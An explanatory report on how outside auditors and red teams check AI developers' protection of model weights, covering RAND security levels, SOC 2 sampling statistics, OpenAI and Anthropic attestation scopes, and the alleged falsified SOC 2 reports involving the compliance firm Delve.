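# Independent audits and expert red-teaming of AI developers' security programmes

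## What is protected and how outsiders check it

Independent audits and expert red-teaming let outsiders check how well an AI company protects its systems against theft and tampering. An auditor examines the company's protective measures and the records those measures produce. A red team attacks the company, with its permission, and reports how far it got. Banks, software firms and governments have used both for decades. The practice is newer at AI developers, where much of it focuses on one asset, the model weights.

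Model weights are the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model on very large amounts of data, and they hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights deserve special protection because a thief who copies them gets the model without the combination of money, chips, data and know-how needed to train it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief still needs its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

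When a model's weights are stolen, the loss of safeguards matters more to the public than the loss of money. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask and block dangerous answers. Anthropic, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), pointed out that a thief who runs the model on other machines escapes both. The company worried most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A would-be attacker typically needs many exchanges with a model over a long time to get such help, and stolen weights make those exchanges possible.

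Tampering changes what a model does without taking its weights from the developer. An attacker might slip corrupted examples into the training data (poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, warns that such attacks could sabotage research or corrupt security work that companies give to models. The warning mainly concerns developers close to automating their own AI research. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so its widely used scale does not measure protection against tampering.

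RAND argued that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond the company, so outsiders need to understand how the company's measures translate into actual security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, calling on Washington to stop treating AI developers' security as a private business decision and treat it as a national security responsibility.

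### Controls, and two ways they fail

A security programme is all the people, rules and technical measures a developer uses to protect its systems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of rules called ASL-3, it had added more than 100 measures, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Each measure is called a control. The shortest definition of a control from NIST, the American standards agency, is "a protection measure for a system".

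Anthropic, for example, uses two-party approval to protect model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one employee's account, or a dishonest employee acting alone, would still lack the second approval. Two dishonest employees could defeat the control together, so NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the approvers.

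A limit on outbound data instead slows theft, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Sending out two terabytes takes about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives defenders time to notice. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data transfers across the boundary around the weights, with larger transfers carried on encrypted storage devices. They concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

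Whether either control is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and by which routes. Anthropic's names the weights as the asset, lists the attackers it has in view (criminal groups and corporate spies among them), and sets out six routes:

- employees' devices
- suppliers
- physical attacks
- cloud systems
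- the widening of limited access rights
- the removal of data

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and warns that a strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another. If a research server holds a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy and avoid the two-party approval that protects the main one.

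Even within its scope, a control can fail in its design or in its operation. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would meet its aim if it worked as described. Suppose the approval software accepts any two accounts, and one engineer holds two. The software works as described, but the engineer can open the weights alone. *Operating effectiveness* is whether the control did work as described throughout a stated period. Suppose the company fixes the flaw, but an administrator switches off the second approval for a weekend in March to deal with an outage, and four people each open the weights without it. A tester who tries the system in April finds it working. The gap appears only in the March records, so an auditor has to examine the whole period to find it, usually by sampling requests.

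Financial auditors use the same two terms, and in the United States PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the rules for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting. NIST's definition of *security control assessment* covers both ideas, because the assessor determines how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

### The RAND security levels

Two companies can each have a sound threat model and still prepare for very different attackers. The best-known common scale comes from a 2024 RAND study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' staff, time, money and existing access, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes the scale as a standard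 that many frontier developers now use.

| Level | Attacker the developer can keep out | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access |
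| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the four levels below it. A system at one of those levels "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, or most of them, whereas the phrase for SL5 is "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

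Each level has a list of measures. For example, SL3 adds approval by more than one person, and SL4 adds hardware limits on outbound data. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. So nobody can formally pass or fail SL3, and any rating on the scale is the assessor's judgement.

Two competent raters would agree more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. RAND's experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The estimates behind the levels also cover only a single operation, and a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least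 one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

RAND made minor revisions to the study in June 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change in July 2026 by extending the framework. It kept the five levels for weights, renamed WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. An engineer can give away such a technique in a short conversation, which neither a limit on outbound data nor an approval rule for weights would prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. A rating of "level 3" is therefore incomplete unless the rater names the asset.

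### Forms of outside checking

Outsiders can test a security programme in several ways, each of which reveals something different. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to two-party approval.

| Form | What the outsiders do | Question it answers | Applied to two-party approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An accountant tests controls against stated criteria and signs an opinion, as in a SOC 2 report | Do the controls meet the criteria and, if the report covers a period, did they work throughout it? | Did the requests in the sample have a second approver? |
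| Certification | A certification body compares the company with a standard such as ISO 27001 and issues a certificate | Does the company manage its security as the standard requires? | Does the company review such controls and correct their faults? |
| Penetration test | Testers search a defined set of systems for exploitable weaknesses | Can these testers break these systems in the time they have? | Can a tester forge an approval? |
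| Security red team | Experts imitate a real attacker against the whole organisation | Could such an attacker reach the goal, and would anyone notice? | Can the team trick an approver, or find a route that needs no approval? |
| Bug bounty | Anyone eligible may report weaknesses for a reward | What do many people find when the offer stands open? | Has anyone found a flaw in the approval software, if the offer includes it? |
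| Competitive challenge | People or AI systems attack a target under set rules, for rank or money | Who can break this target under these rules? | Nothing, unless the organisers make the approval system a target |
| Review of a published risk assessment | Experts examine the company's written case that its risks are acceptable | Do the conclusions follow from the evidence? | Does the company give good reason to think the control stops the attackers it names? |

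Attestation and certification cover a broad range of controls, including many that an attacker might never encounter. Attack-based tests examine a few routes in depth. A red team that reaches the weights has proved that a way in exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence of security because the team may only have lacked time, skill or permission. RAND therefore asks for more at each level. At SL2 it expects external reviews and a bug bounty. At SL3 it wants an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to designs and code and also tests what an insider could do. SL4 adds actual attempts to extract the weights, and testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A company that reports only that outsiders "red-teamed" it omits most of what a reader needs to judge the result.

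What a test targets also matters. In its 2025 account, Anthropic described a bug bounty for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse, and another bounty programme in which outsiders probe its infrastructure and product for weaknesses that could expose the weights. A jailbreak shows that a user can misuse the model through the normal service, not that a thief could steal the weights.

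### What independence means

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has examined. How much confidence is justified depends partly on the examiner's skill and partly on how far the company could steer the examination. A company can do this mainly by paying the examiner, setting the scope, controlling access to evidence, and deciding what is published.

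Companies usually pay for their own audits. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for an auditor who will be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

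The scope of an audit can decide its result before testing begins. If a company asks for an opinion on two-party approval at its main store of model weights but leaves out its research servers, a careful auditor may correctly report that the control works, and readers will learn nothing about copies of the weights elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

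Access to evidence varies just as widely. One auditor may see the written policy and a few screenshots that the company picked, while another may see the complete access log and choose which requests to examine. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

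What outsiders learn from an assessment depends on who controls its publication. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers now grant access to non-public information mostly through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The proposed alternative is a full report for the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the public. The company could correct factual errors but would have no undue influence on the conclusions. If a company can veto publication, favourable findings are more likely to appear than unfavourable ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of published findings means that nobody looked or that somebody found a problem.

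## A SOC 2 Type 2 examination and its samples

Companies that run online services often give business customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report as evidence of their security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. In a Type 2 examination, an independent accountant tests whether the company's controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period, such as a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold Type 2 reports.

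The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. The AICPA standard for such work also requires a written opinion and an auditor independent of the company, according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a 2018 Wiley guide for accountants.

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is publicly available on the company's website and covers the year from August 2024 to July 2025. ANS is a British cloud-hosting firm with 702 employees. It has no model weights to protect, so the examples below also use two-party approval of access to weights.

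### What the company decides before testing starts

The company's managers first write a description of the system, covering its services, equipment, software, staff and procedures, and stating where the system ends. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) sets the benchmarks for writing and judging this description. The managers also sign an assertion that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked. The auditor examines those claims.

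ANS Group limited the examination to work done at its Manchester facilities and excluded Microsoft's Azure hosting services, although its own description lists Azure as the primary infrastructure. The auditor therefore did not examine Azure, and the opinion holds only if Azure's controls also worked. It also assumes that ANS's customers carried out the controls assigned to them. An AI developer that rents its data centres could exclude the data centre operator in the same way. Its auditor might then test who approves access to the model weights without examining the buildings or machines that hold them.

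The managers also choose the criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ANS chose only security. A company can apply the criteria to the whole organisation or only to a subsidiary or division.

The criteria are broad and each company decides how to meet them, so two companies can satisfy the same criterion with controls of very different strength. For instance, one criterion in ANS's report is that the company "assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners". ANS listed an annual vendor risk assessment among its controls for this, and another company might list something stricter.

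In a SOC 2 opinion, the auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". ANS, for example, promised its customers that it would encrypt their data and limit each user to the information their role requires. The theft of a model's weights could harm the public even if every customer's data stayed safe. A SOC 2 auditor may have little reason to test the protection of weights unless the developer includes it in its system requirements.

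### Walkthrough and test of design

The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States, sets standards for audits of financial reporting, not SOC 2 examinations. The main steps are the same, though, and the reasoning applies to both.

An auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, which the PCAOB describes as following a single transaction from its origin to the final records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the people who do the work what the procedure requires of them. To examine two-party approval, an auditor could follow one request from the engineer's login, through the second person's approval and the opening of the weights, until the permission expires.

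This can be enough to test the design. For example, the auditor might ask whether an engineer with two accounts could approve their own request. If so, tidy records cannot make up for the flaw. The auditor also has to consider the people involved. The PCAOB treats a control as deficient if the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A junior employee who cannot realistically refuse a director's request is a poor second approver, even if the software works.

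### Four ways to test operation

Once satisfied with the control's design, the auditor tests whether it worked in practice. The PCAOB names four kinds of test, shown here from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does | Applied to two-party approval |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks staff about the control | Asks the security manager how approvals work |
| Observation | Watches staff perform it | Sits with an approver while requests come in |
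| Inspection | Reads the records it leaves | Matches a logged request to the second person's approval |
| Re-performance | Carries out the control again | Repeats the approver's checks on a past request and compares the result |

The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Observation is limited because people tend to follow a procedure more carefully when an auditor is watching. Inspection can cover the whole period, but its value depends on what the documents can prove. For the criterion on vendors, every test that ANS's auditor listed was an inspection. Several consisted of reading a policy to confirm that a procedure existed, which is fair evidence that the procedure was written down but weak evidence that anyone followed it.

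The same problem affects approvals. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, warned that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. A log may show that a colleague clicked "approve" on every request within three seconds, and an auditor who checks only for the click will record a perfect result. To learn whether the approver would have stopped a bad request, the auditor has to find out what the approver looked at and whether they ever refused one.

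Automated controls need less repeated testing than manual ones. A person may apply a rule inconsistently, but a program that refuses every request without a second approval should keep doing so until somebody changes it. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors test a fully automated control once, as a baseline, and rely on that result in later years. They may do this only if they verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. They must also set a new baseline from time to time.

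The shortcut depends on good evidence that nothing changed. An automated control may rely on data that people edit, such as the table of rates in PCAOB's example of a program that calculates interest. For two-party approval, the equivalent is the list of people who may approve. An administrator who adds a false name to the list defeats the control without changing the program.

### Proving that the population is complete

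Most manual controls leave more records than an auditor can read, so the auditor takes a sample. The auditor first needs to know that the population, meaning every item the control should have applied to, is complete.

The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, explains why with an accounting example. An auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its books will not find them by sampling the recorded sales. The auditor has to start from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

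The approval system's log has the same limitation, because it lists only the requests that people made through that system. If an engineer copied the weights straight from a storage server, the log would have no entry for the auditor to sample. The auditor should instead start from the storage servers' own record of who read the files, and trace each read back to an approval. Someone still has to confirm that this record covers every server that holds a copy of the weights.

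EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that AICPA's revised guidance encourages companies to consider access by contractors, vendors and business partners, and by the system and service accounts that programs use. If an auditor samples only employees' access requests, a contractor or an automated job can open the model weights every day without appearing in the sample.

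In February 2026, the AICPA proposed revising its attestation standards to add provisions on whether the information auditors use as evidence is relevant and reliable. Auditors would also have to consider fraud that affects the subject of the examination. According to *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Bright Defense, the proposal was not final in August 2026, and the planned starting date is June 2029.

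### What a clean sample supports

Once the auditor has a complete population, they can draw a sample. Linford & Co, an accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, says the auditor needs to settle the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable rate of deviation. A deviation is a sampled item on which the control did not work as described. The tolerable rate is the highest rate the auditor would accept while still relying on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests support the conclusion.

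The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a share *p* of all items deviates. A randomly chosen item is then free of deviation with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor picks *n* items at random from a large population, the chance that all of them are free of deviation is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To support a claim that the deviation rate is below some limit, the auditor needs a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the rate were at that limit. With a limit of 10% and a sample of 22, the chance of a clean result is 0.9^22, or 9.8%. This is less than 10%, so auditors say that 22 clean items support the claim with 90% confidence. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 clean items, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. In a PCAOB example, an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items and concludes that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate exceeds 5%.

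If one of the 60 items deviates, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the deviation rate is below about 7.7%, which doesn't support the 5% limit. To allow for one deviation and still support that limit, the auditor should plan for 93 items from the start. In PCAOB's example, two deviations in 60 may be enough to abandon the conclusion.

The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample of 59 supports nearly the same statement about 400,000 requests as about 4,000. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work, but it also means that a large company may show its auditor no more items than a small one does.

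All of this assumes that every item had a fair chance of selection. The PCAOB wants auditors to choose from the entire period where they can, and ordinarily to count an item as a deviation if they cannot test it, for example because the record is missing. The formula does not apply if the company picks the items or offers only those from a quiet month. It also does not apply if nobody ran the tests, which is the concern behind the allegations of falsified reports involving the compliance company Delve.

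### A year of 4,000 requests

Suppose a developer's staff made 4,000 requests to access model weights in a year, and 40 of them (1%) had no valid second approval. Some engineers may have approved their own requests through a second account, and others may have used an emergency procedure when there was no emergency. The auditor has a complete list of the requests and selects a sample at random.

A sample of 25 will contain at least one of the 40 unapproved requests about 22% of the time. So in nearly four cases out of five, an auditor who makes no mistakes will still find nothing wrong. A clean sample of 25 supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unapproved requests is below about 11%, which in this population could mean up to about 450 of them.

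The next column of the table is based on the weekend in March when four people opened the weights without a second approval. The last column is based on a hypothetical year in which only one request was a malicious bypass.

| Sample size | Chance of finding at least one of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of 4 | Chance of including the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 45% | 6% | 1.5% |
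| 300 | 95% | 27% | 7.5% |

The auditor would have to test 3,800 of the 4,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including the single malicious one, and would still have to recognise it.

Sampling is a good way to measure how often a control fails in ordinary use. If a fifth of all requests lacked approval, a sample of 25 would almost certainly reveal it. This is useful because a company that skips approvals every day will have trouble noticing when an attacker takes advantage of the habit. But a thief needs to succeed only once to steal the weights, and a tolerable rate of 5% would allow 200 unapproved openings a year in this example. Such a rate can be reasonable in financial auditing, because many deviations cause no error in the accounts. PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised but lacks evidence of approval. Most of the 40 requests are probably harmless in the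 same way, but a low failure rate does not prevent a theft if one more request comes from a thief.

### Looking beyond a random sample

Auditors' oldest reply to this objection is to examine the important items individually rather than leave them to chance. The PCAOB's rules for testing the amounts in accounts require this for any item for which auditors cannot justify the risk of sampling, and let them sample the rest. An auditor of access to model weights could examine every request made at night, every use of the emergency procedure, every unusually large transfer, and every approval that a manager obtained from a subordinate. If 80 requests meet these criteria and the malicious one is among them, the auditor is certain to examine it.

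The auditor cannot use those 80 to estimate how often the control fails overall, because they are not typical. A careful insider may also know what looks suspicious and make the request during working hours, with a plausible reason. Partly for this reason, the PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

Testing a different population can also help. The weekend in March is hard to find among 4,000 requests, but what happened then began with one change to the approval software's settings. If administrators made 15 such changes in the year, an auditor can check them all in an afternoon.

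A short program could also test the entire population of 4,000 requests. It could compare them with the staff directory and check that two different people were involved, that the second had the right to approve, and that the approval came before the weights were opened. It would find all 40 faulty requests if the faults are visible in the data, but it would miss an approval that a dishonest colleague gave willingly or that an attacker gave from a stolen account, because those records look correct. The PCAOB warns in its sampling standard that an auditor who uses the wrong procedure can miss a problem even after testing every item.

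Because the examination is annual, a theft in March may not come to light until the autumn, long after the thief has begun using the weights. Continuous monitoring runs the same checks within minutes and alerts the company's security staff. The auditor then tests the monitor instead of sampling requests, including whether it covers every storage server and whether anyone responds to its alerts.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include continuous auditing among the options for AI developers' own audit departments. They report that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit cycle may span three of them. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take time from development and safety teams. Access to technical information such as logs improves assurance but adds a security risk, because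 an audit tool that can read every weight-access log is itself a target for attackers.

### From deviations to an opinion

When auditors find a deviation, they have to decide how much it matters. The PCAOB asks them to consider the cause as well as the count, and to give an intentional irregularity broader consideration than an error. An engineer who forgets to ask for approval during an outage and one who forges an approval each produce one deviation, but the forgery should lead the auditor to ask what else that engineer did and which other controls rely on the same people.

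A control can have a few deviations without failing, and it can fail without changing the auditor's opinion. ANS Group, for example, required its staff to acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year, but the auditor sampled 25 current employees and found that none had done so. If the auditor chose them at random, applying the sampling formula in reverse gives 95% confidence that at least 88% of the staff had not complied.

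The auditor nevertheless concluded that ANS's controls had "operated effectively" in all material respects. It could do so because a SOC 2 opinion concerns the criteria as a whole rather than each control, and the company can have other controls that serve the same criteria. Few customers would consider an unsigned handbook a serious risk. But anyone who read only the opinion would not know that one control had failed every time the auditor tested it.

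ANS's managers said they request the acknowledgement as part of annual staff reviews, and that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity". Those absences can hardly account for gaps in 25 out of 25 cases. The auditor did not test the explanation, as the report indicates by placing it in a separate section of information from the company.

A customer who cares about a particular control, such as two-party approval, should therefore check the table of tests to see whether the control is listed, how the auditor tested it, and what the auditor found, because the phrase "SOC 2 compliant" on a website doesn't include this information.

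### Type 1 reports and ISO 27001

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had an auditor assess the design of the security controls on its testing platform as of August 1, 2025 (*System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, 2025). Such a report can be a sensible first step for a young organisation, which may not yet have a year of records to sample. But in financial auditing, PCAOB says that an equivalent report without tests of controls gives no evidence that the controls operated effectively.

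Even a Type 2 report goes out of date. ANS's auditor cautioned readers against assuming that its conclusions would hold in the future, because conditions change and compliance may decline. Customers can at least check that there are no gaps between the periods covered by successive reports.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning how the company identifies security risks, assigns responsibility and corrects faults. The certificate is short and often public, but unlike the Type 2 report on ANS, it does not list each control with its sample and result.

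### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's attestations cover

OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. Both address four of AICPA's five categories, all except processing integrity. Customers with an account can read the full report, while the public can see the ISO 27001 certificate. That certificate concerns the management system for ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the company's API, through which other firms' software uses its models.

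OpenAI also publishes a list of what each framework covers, *Product compliance status* (2026). As of July 28, 2026, it listed eight business products and programmes, including the API, several versions of ChatGPT for organisations, and the coding assistant Codex. Two products for government customers had separate US government authorisations. The list does not include training clusters, research systems, the storage of model weights or the consumer version of ChatGPT.

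OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page comes closest to describing a wider scope. The company says its SOC 2 examination covers controls for the API and ChatGPT business services, and that an auditor evaluated the infrastructure that supports them. Its management system under ISO 42001, a newer standard for organisations that make or use AI, covers its "AI products and models". That wording includes models, but a management system for AI is different from a test of who can copy the weights. OpenAI also claims a Level 1 evaluation by an industry registry called STAR, though the badge beside this claim reads "Self-Assessment".

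Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Customers can request copies. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a 2026 document from Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, says the API's processing takes place in a "production environment" (the systems that serve customers) that a SOC 2 Type 2 auditor had assessed.

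Some model weights probably fall within these boundaries. Servers need a working copy of the model to answer customers' questions, so an examination of the serving infrastructure may include controls on the machines that hold those copies. But developers also keep weights, including those of unreleased models, where they train and study their models, and neither company's public statements of scope mention those places. The full reports may describe a broader scope, but without them, the attestations are not evidence that an auditor tested the security of training clusters or the main weight storage.

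Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view of the industry. They say SOC 2 and ISO certificates strengthen confidence in specific technical claims. But they find little evidence that outside assurance yet covers developers' wider governance and organisational controls, or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

### Tests written for model developers

A SOC 2 auditor could close much of this gap by using tests that others have published. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that also runs the STAR registry, released a set in June 2026 called *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. One of the first steps is to obtain the developer's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that they cover model training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. An auditor who did this at OpenAI or Anthropic would establish whether those systems are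 in scope, which the public lists leave unclear.

The guidelines also apply the rule about complete populations to models. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model the company developed or modified during the period and checks it against training logs, code repositories for model designs, and deployment systems. Suppose the inventory lists 30 models, but the training logs show 34 jobs that produced weights. The auditor can then ask where the other four sets of weights are and who can open them. A general SOC 2 test of access rights might miss those weights, because it starts from the systems the company listed.

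To guard against tampering, the guidelines also call on auditors to verify that developers sign model weights and validate them before deployment. A digital signature is a code that the developer calculates from the exact contents of a file with a secret key. If an attacker later alters even one number in the weights, the signature no longer matches, and the deployment system should refuse the file. An auditor could re-perform this control by changing a test file and trying to deploy it. Signing does not prevent copying or reveal a backdoor that entered the model during training, before signing.

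Auditors still need judgement when they follow these guidelines. Many of the steps only require them to check that a policy exists and that somebody reviewed it within the year, which is the same weak kind of inspection that appears in ANS's report. For the check on model development, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for a "representative sample" of models without giving a number, so the limits of small samples apply here too. The auditor may be able to avoid them more easily than with 4,000 access requests, because a developer with 34 models can show the auditor every one.

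## The Delve allegations and the independence of auditors

In March 2026, an anonymous author alleged that hundreds of companies held SOC 2 reports that auditors had signed without doing the tests described in them. The companies were customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software for collecting audit evidence and introduces customers to auditors. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve denies the allegations, which were still unproven in late May (Chio, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, 2026).

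The dispute matters to AI developers because an attacker can reach them through their suppliers, and a supplier's SOC 2 report may be the only evidence of its security that a developer sees.

### What the leaked files contained

The pseudonymous author DeepDelver worked for one Delve customer and compared notes with people at others. In late December 2025, hundreds of customers were told by email that a publicly accessible Delve spreadsheet contained links to their confidential draft audit reports. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed 575 files from the leak, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 Type 2 reports.

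A sentence from the section in which a company describes its own security appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. Another sentence, which contained a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Later accounts often call the 493 reports "nearly identical", which a search for single sentences can't prove. But DeepDelver also found that customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart. The passages about cloud hosting differed only in the name of the customer's provider.

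Companies can reasonably start their descriptions from a template, but identical results from the auditor are much harder to explain. Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and findings while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were still blank. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number beneath the opinion.

All 259 Type 2 reports contained the conclusion that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. All 259 also recorded no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. The auditor's finding on a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks was again that there had been no incidents, although an auditor can check for insurance by reading the policy.

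A small start-up may well go three months without a security incident, but it's less likely that none of these companies lost a customer. If each had an independent 5% chance of losing one, the chance that none of 259 did would be about two in a million. The files included some test entries and repeated drafts, so there were fewer than 259 companies, but even with 150 the chance would be less than one in 2,000.

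DeepDelver compared drafts with published final reports, including those of the companies Ziina and Cluely, and found no difference except the audit firm's digital signature. The final reports are better evidence than the drafts because the draft wording could have been an innocent default that auditors replaced once they had done their work.

### Delve's replies

Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on March 20, that it does not issue reports. By its account, it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Delve said overlapping language is normal because many customers adopt the same standard controls. It described its ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points that customers must revise. Delve did not explain in the response why drafts contained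 test results when, by its own account, testing had not yet begun.

Delve's second reply, in early April, was more conciliatory about its service, though more hostile to its critics. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, stopped all automation that interacts with audit workflows, and promised customers direct contact with their auditors. These changes address the weaknesses that DeepDelver described, but they are not an admission of fabrication.

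Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. In December, he had told customers that the document became public through human error. Either account could explain how the files got out, but neither makes them less authentic, and Kaushik called the spreadsheet "our audit tracking spreadsheet". His objection that the posts take material out of context is stronger. An independent investigator could settle it by examining the auditors' working papers, which should record what they tested and when.

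Some investors and customers distanced themselves from Delve without waiting for such an investigation. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The investment firm Insight Partners took down its post about investing in Delve, according to a timeline by the software vendor TierZero. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x had announced moves to rival platforms. These decisions show a loss of confidence, but a company may cut ties simply to protect its reputation.

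### What the alleged practices would remove

Each alleged practice would remove a different part of a genuine examination.

| Alleged practice | What the examination would lose |
|---|---|
| Delve supplies minutes of board meetings that never took place | Inspection of real records, because the auditor reads a document with no event behind it |
| Delve marks training and device checks as complete for employees who did neither | Detection of deviations, because every sampled employee passes |
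| Customers share one system description | The walkthrough, in which the auditor compares the description with the actual system |
| Every report records no incidents and no departing customers | The search for missing items, for example in support tickets or billing records |
| Drafts contain tests and results before the auditor sees evidence | Tests designed for the company, and a conclusion based on what they find |
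| The audit firm signs the draft unchanged | The independent judgement that customers are paying for |

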